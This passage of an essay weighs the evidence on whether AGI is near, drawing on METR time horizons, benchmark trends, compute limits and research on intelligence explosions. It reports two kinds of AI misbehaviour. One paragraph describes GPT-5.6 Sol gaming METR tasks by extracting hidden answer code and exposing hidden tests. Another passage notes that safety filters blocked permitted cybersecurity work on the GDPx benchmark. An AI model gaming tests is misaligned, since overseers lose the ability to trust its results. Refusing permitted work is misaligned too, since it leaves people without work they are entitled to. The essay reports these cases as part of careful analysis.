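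Robots can already do some useful manual work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* in November 2026. But it still failed once in every 25 attempts, in a factory where the parts and lighting change very little. Brooks's argument therefore still looks strong for plumbing or nursing, but like Winfield's point about bodies, it matters only if AGI has to do physical work.

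### Memory

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, is enthusiastic about AI but thinks AGI is further off than many of his former colleagues do. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said one reason was that people can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. A person who spends a day on a problem keeps some of what they learned after a night's sleep, and Karpathy sees nothing comparable in language models.

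It is hard to keep training a model on each day's work because the same parameters store many different things, so changing them to fit a new fact can damage old knowledge. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes a lot of computation when a model was trained on most of the internet. A company would also have to stop users from teaching its model falsehoods or bad habits.

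Developers mostly work around the problem by letting a model keep written notes and look them up later. The Provider Adapter results show how much better a model can perform when it keeps more of its earlier work. Notes may be enough for facts, such as which client expects a phone call, but they are less suitable for skills. Someone can read a book about negotiating and still be bad at it, and an experienced negotiator would struggle to write down everything they know.

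Judging by the published evidence, nobody has solved continual learning. Astra learns very well within a session, which makes it easier to notice that it doesn't keep learning afterwards.

### Reliability

LeCun and Karpathy both worry about small errors that add up over a long task. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps:

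0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises to 90%. For 1,000 steps it is back to 37%, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate about a tenth as high for the same chance of success. At Tesla, Karpathy learned that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. He calls this the "march of nines", and it means a good demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

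The calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the result. Programmers make many mistakes but find most of them by running the program. A system that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and corrects none. Today's models do correct themselves, which is why they can produce long proofs and large programs, contrary to what LeCun's version of the argument suggests. They correct themselves best where a computer can check the result, which fits Marcus's expectation about where they will succeed.

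One of Marcus's favourite examples from 2025 was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found that leading models solved it with a few discs but failed completely with about ten. Solving it with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. Marcus noted that Simon had solved the puzzle with symbolic AI in the 1950s. Critics replied that the researchers had made the models write out every move, and that the models could easily write a short program to solve it. The critics were right about what the models could do with a computer, but people can often follow a simple procedure for a long time without one, and the models had failed to carry out a procedure they could describe correctly.

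Newer models aren't always more reliable. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse at "many forms of usefulness", and kept using an older model from a rival company. This is one user's opinion, but someone who needs work done may care more about usefulness than intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts many of these criticisms. In interviews and talks in 2025 and 2026, he said that current systems lack continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He calls a model inconsistent if it can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but makes mistakes in school mathematics when someone words a question differently. He also wants systems to be capable of real invention. He suggests testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at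 general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026, even if they hold up, mostly answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, whereas Einstein had to find the right question. Hardly any human would meet Einstein's standard, but Hassabis needs it because his idea of AGI includes matching the best human minds.

### Not enough, or not soon?

The most quoted evidence that experts share these doubts is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

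The respondents chose to take part, and about two-thirds of them worked at universities, so they may not represent the whole field. When AAAI published the survey, the leading models could solve hardly any of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but by July 2026 they had almost mastered them. Some respondents may well have changed their minds since then, as Chollet did about his forecast.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its age, because it isn't clear what would count as a current approach. A system like Astra began as a language model, but it also learned by trial and error, keeps notes and writes its own tools. One respondent might call this scaling, while another might call it the new approach they had said was necessary. If such a system became an AGI, Marcus could fairly claim that language models alone had not been enough, and OpenAI could just as fairly claim that language models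 had been the main ingredient.

People who doubt that scaling is enough disagree about how long human-level AI will take. LeCun rejects language models as a route to it more firmly than almost anyone, yet he wrote in 2024 that reaching it would take several years, if not a decade. Hassabis thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary, and he runs a laboratory that is trying to make them. Allen and Greaves also thought a breakthrough was necessary, but they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

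Two respondents could agree about scaling and still make very different forecasts. Suppose both give scaling a 20% chance of being enough for AGI, so both would have answered "unlikely" and been counted in the 76%. Both also put the chance of AGI within five years at 60% if scaling is enough. If it isn't, AGI needs a new idea. One respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers will find that idea and use it to build AGI within five years, and the other puts this at 5%. The first respondent's overall estimate of the chance of AGI within five years is 36% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%), and the second's is 16%.

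## Does the measured rate of progress point to AGI soon?

People who think AGI is near rely mainly on measurements. AI systems have improved very fast on several tests, and at a fairly steady rate, so it is tempting to extend the line and see when it reaches human level. This argument has three premises:

1. The tests measure abilities that matter in real work.
2. The improvement will continue at about the same rate.
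3. A system at the end of the trend would be an AGI.

The second premise is plausible for the next year or two. The other two are only partly true.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most famous of these trends comes from METR. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

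1. METR pays people to do each task as fast as they can. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools.
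3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve amounts to a short formula:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

The number k is larger when the success rate falls more sharply as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and k is 1. Its odds of success on a 16-hour task are 1 to 1, or 50%. On a four-hour task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a one-hour task they are 16 to 1, or 94%. On a 64-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%.

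A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem.

### From three minutes to a working week

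| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

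From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months. But the rate depends on which years are counted. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps speeding up from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on a new set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the old set. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows seventeenfold.

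METR extended the series in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The table's figure for Astra comes from the same report.

In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that stops a few odd results from having too much influence. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the table's values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which predate it, may be somewhat too high. But a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so at four months per doubling it delays any predicted date by less than six weeks.

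A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months each. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on that set. The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

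Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it included code in its early submissions to expose the hidden tests. The horizon is much shorter if METR counts such runs as failures than if it counts them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

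### Seven more doublings

A working year is about 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), which is 125 times as long as 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working year takes about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128), or 28 months at four months per doubling and 49 months at seven. The table repeats this calculation from two other starting points.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
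|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 9.0 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 5.6 | August 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates in the table are the strongest evidence that AGI might be near, because they all fall before the end of 2031, but none of them is a date for AGI itself. The first and third rows give dates when a model might complete half of a set of year-long software projects, a success rate that would be too low for a human employee.

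The second row starts from an 80% horizon of four hours, the figure Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the horizons at the two success rates can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Even an 80% success rate would be poor in many jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar. That may be right, but the trend would start from much shorter tasks. On the simple curve described earlier, a model with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

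### Two other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The fitted values let Epoch compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

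GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months, which fits METR's results well.

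The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Some models also stand out less on the index. Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm when it reached the top of METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was not far off the ECI trend.

Progress has been more startling on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that researchers could no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

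The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may therefore have lost points for correct answers, but this can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for another 42% of the problems, it would have scored less than half.

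In July 2025, a score near 100% on research mathematics might have sounded like proof of AGI, but few people accept it as proof now that a model has achieved it. One reason for doubt, apart from any change in standards, is that the problems, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, are much better defined than most jobs.

### Do the tests measure real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He stresses several differences that METR had already listed. A computer marks the tasks, so they leave little room for judgement. They involve no colleagues or competitors, they seldom require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people, and that they were an unrepresentative group.

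"Almost nothing" is too strong, because the tasks include real debugging and machine-learning work, and a model that could do none of them would be no use as a programmer. But METR agrees that untidiness matters. Models did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test did. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that a colleague would refuse to use it.

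The trend also appears outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving cars and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. A long horizon in one area is therefore a poor guide to the level in another, though it is some evidence that the other area is improving too.

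Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which are harder to dismiss as artificial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but at only 35% of those that involved launching it.

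One can fit a rough curve like METR's to each month's two figures by treating each figure as the success rate in the middle of its range. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is far below a working week, but it has doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's horizon. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. By this calculation, the agents can now do many more long tasks but are not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

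This helps to explain why Naam sees a growing gap between forecasts and reality, since he concentrates on 80% success. He puts that horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in that area may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for this leaves a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. At four months each, that would delay the forecasts by only eight months, but the delay could be much longer if the 80% horizon has stalled at these companies.

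A new test of office work gives an even less flattering result. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which gives agents up to eight hours for tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law. In a finance task, an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. The models' safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in fields like cybersecurity. The tasks also came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have an interest in showing that models still need more of it. Even with these caveats, a score of 12% gives little reason to think that AI can do a week of anybody's work.

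The effect on finished products is smaller still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI's effects on the code people write, the software they release and downloads of that software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

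A difference like this can arise even if the code is good. Suppose a new release takes 100 hours of work, including 36 hours of coding. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13, so the release takes 77 hours and the team can publish 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only about 56%, because the team would still spend 64 hours on things like deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers.

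Downloads are weaker evidence about what AI can do, since people don't need twice as many apps just because programmers can write them. But the small rise in releases is a reason not to assume that an AI that can write code can do a programmer's whole job, including the other 64 hours of work, as an AGI would have to.

### Can the trend continue?

METR has compared several curves with its data and found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line. It sees no sign yet of the growth levelling off. This is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first. A forecast therefore also depends on what is causing the progress and whether there will be enough of those causes to sustain it.

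One cause of this progress is increased computing power. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. Much of that growth has come from higher spending. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. At that rate, their spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present US economy. Investors might pay for that if AI were already earning enormous sums, but otherwise the growth has to slow before then.

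Physical limits could also slow this growth. A data centre five times as big as Colossus 2 would need the output of about five large nuclear reactors, and new power stations and grid connections can take years. The supply of chips depends on a few very expensive factories. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch concluded that power and chips were the tightest limits, but that by 2030 a developer could probably still train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Growth of four times a year would lead to roughly that level, so these limits need not stop the trend this decade, though they make it much less likely to continue through the next one.

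If computing power grew half as fast from now on and progress slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. The seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would then end in November 2030 instead of July 2028. The delay might be shorter, because better algorithms also drive progress, although researchers need computing power to test them.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, the fastest doubling times are a poor basis for forecasting, because sustaining the recent pace would take ever larger increases in spending. The other main explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could keep progress going even if spending slowed.

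Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from this method. At first it used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it greatly without adding much to the total. Once its share is large, the same increase requires far more computing power. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the total, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, but if it accounts for half, using ten times as much makes the total five and a half times as large.

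Ord is also concerned about the cost of using the models. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so some of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer. A company has to pay for that extra reasoning every time somebody uses the model, whereas training is a one-time cost.

Epoch replies that this second cost is temporary, because later models reach the same level with less computation. In 2025 it found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. This answers the worry that new abilities will stay expensive well, but it doesn't show that the best models will keep improving at the same rate. Ord's point about training still holds. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, but he predicted a slowdown from 2027, so his forecast has not yet been tested.

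Even if a system can do a long task, it may be a waste of money, and there is some evidence that cost already matters. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised. METR calculated the budget above which a person would be better value. That budget was zero for the weakest models and about $3,300 for the best. METR stresses that the cost of human work in this comparison is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

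The trend looks likely to continue for the next year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's data, saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or training data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident of this, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

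### What lies at the end of the line

Even if the trend continues and a model completes half of a set of year-long software projects in 2028, success at software alone would not meet Legg's definition of AGI or the Forecasting Research Institute's. A higher ECI score wouldn't show whether a model is AGI either, because no point on that scale corresponds to human-level ability.

Still, such a model would be very different from today's. A person who spends a year on one project has to remember what went wrong in March and avoid repeating it in October. A model probably could not complete many projects of that length without a good substitute for continual learning, whether written notes or something better. The trend may therefore continue only if developers solve some of the problems that sceptics point to.

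METR's November update suggests that AI may take longer to acquire judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training a model for such work is hard because nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth starting.

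The gap between software and the slowest abilities therefore matters as much as the rate of progress in software. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for some important kind of desk work is 1,000 times shorter than for software, so that a model with a 16-hour horizon for software has a horizon of about a minute for that work. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. If both horizons double every four months, software would reach a year-long horizon in July 2028 and the desk work would reach it 40 months later, in November 2031. If they double every seven months, the desk work would reach it in 2036.

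## Could AI that does AI research bring AGI sooner?

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. If better AI finds improvements faster, and those improvements lead to still better AI, progress could become much faster than the trends that METR and Epoch have measured. But the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

### From Good's machine to automated research

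The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in a 1965 paper, published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* quotes his view that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.

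Good's date was wrong, but that doesn't refute his argument. Its weak point is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that such a machine may not cause an explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

Today's version of the argument only requires AI to be good at AI research, which is largely programming and running experiments, rather than to surpass people at everything. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before AGI exists and then produce it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on better software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually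 take years to reach a data centre.

They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a mathematical extreme in which AI's capabilities become infinite by a finite date. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone is enough to make progress keep getting faster, even if a company adds no staff or computing power.

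"Recursive self-improvement" has even more meanings. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own improvement, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He is clearly right in the first sense, but not in the second.

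### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. When it doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder to find, as Winfield also expected. If it takes 1.5 times as much work and there are twice as many researchers, they need three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, they need one and a half times as long. In general:

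time for next doubling = time for last doubling × increase in work ÷ 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | About 3 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | About 13 years |

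If the work triples each time, progress fades even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion.

If the work grows only 1.5 times, the formula fits an infinite number of doublings into four years. That can't happen in practice, because something else would eventually limit the pace. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a three-month training run, progress would stop speeding up at four doublings a year, which is still a sixteenfold annual improvement.

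Toby Ord, who expects progress to slow from 2027, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists' models have neglected the generation time, which is the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. He also argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than those models suggest, and describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

The example also assumes that AI does all the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI became.

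### What the companies have measured

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. These figures cover work that Claude completes by itself while people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend on how well Claude can judge its own independence.

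Even if the rating is accurate, Claude is far from automating research if it leads only 26% of the work. If that share took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be about 35% faster. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, since people have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

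In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

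By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Its researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase isn't due to the agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

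These figures measure how much work AI does, not how good the research is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested quality using two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the questions, had a similar outcome. The experiment covered only two questions, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but it assessed the quality of the research directly.

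There is also some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top conference. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But in November METR still found that AI had difficulty judging which project is worth starting, and choosing a good next step is only part of that judgement.

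Ramez Naam is unimpressed by the companies' data, and in September he saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. He is too pessimistic about long tasks, which the agents now finish much more often than in March, but he has a point about their reliability on short ones.

The most direct measure is how much faster a company's models improve. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, but the estimate was very uncertain, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI. A speed-up from AI of, say, 1.6 times would fit both findings.

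### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index and algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Their calculation has three main steps:

1. Both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They infer that each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the last.
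2. Judging by how scores rise with computing power, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To make progress accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points therefore have to more than double the research effort. This works out at about 15% for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

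The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

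This is good evidence that the average gain since early 2025 was below their threshold, but weaker evidence about the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, it would be 9% a point. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 10% if a doubling of research effort produced one and a half doublings of efficiency instead of one.

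Even if progress did start to accelerate, the acceleration might soon stop. Some algorithms are close to their limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, progress will be fast until those apples are gone, then return to human speed unless the next robot can reach higher.

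Computing power for experiments may be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the available chips, and would also need some of those chips to run. Still, two of the paper's authors write in a METR note about it that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

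### Why some leading scientists take it seriously

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company scientists signed in a personal capacity.

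They say that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but these do not predict when AGI or an intelligence explosion will arrive. They say the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

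Their case that an explosion is possible rests mainly on r, the return to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If twice as many researchers can do twice as much work, these estimates mean that each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work as the last. Progress would then speed up, as in the top row of the table.

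They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That result depends heavily on the starting speed. Estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months at the slower rate and every 3.6 months at the faster one. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the pace becomes ten times as fast after 27 months with the slower start and 13 months with the faster one.

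It depends even more on r, the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate at 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and fading. Both estimates come from years when people did most of the research and companies kept adding computing power, so neither shows what would happen if millions of AI researchers had to share a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as leading models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

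The paper makes a good case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, but not for expecting one by a particular date. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much research AI does, how fast it progresses and how they divide their spending. These reports would help settle the question.

### Would faster AI research produce AGI?

Faster research would matter most to people who think AGI is far off, because they could be right about how much work remains and still be badly wrong about the date. Suppose AGI requires another 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI took over all the research, and the pace rose steadily to ten times its present level over 18 months and stayed there, the same work would take about three years.

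But this applies only to research that AI can speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI can quickly test whether a change makes a program faster, but not whether a new way of teaching children works. They think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities in the near term. This might produce remarkable mathematics and software while progress on less clearly defined work remained slow.

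Even a narrow acceleration of AI research could help researchers find an algorithm for continual learning, which current systems lack. Such an algorithm would let a model learn from a few examples and keep what it has learned, so the model might pick up many other jobs by doing them. This is more likely if continual learning requires many experiments, which AI could speed up, than if it requires a kind of idea that AI has not yet shown it can produce.

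### Slowing down on purpose

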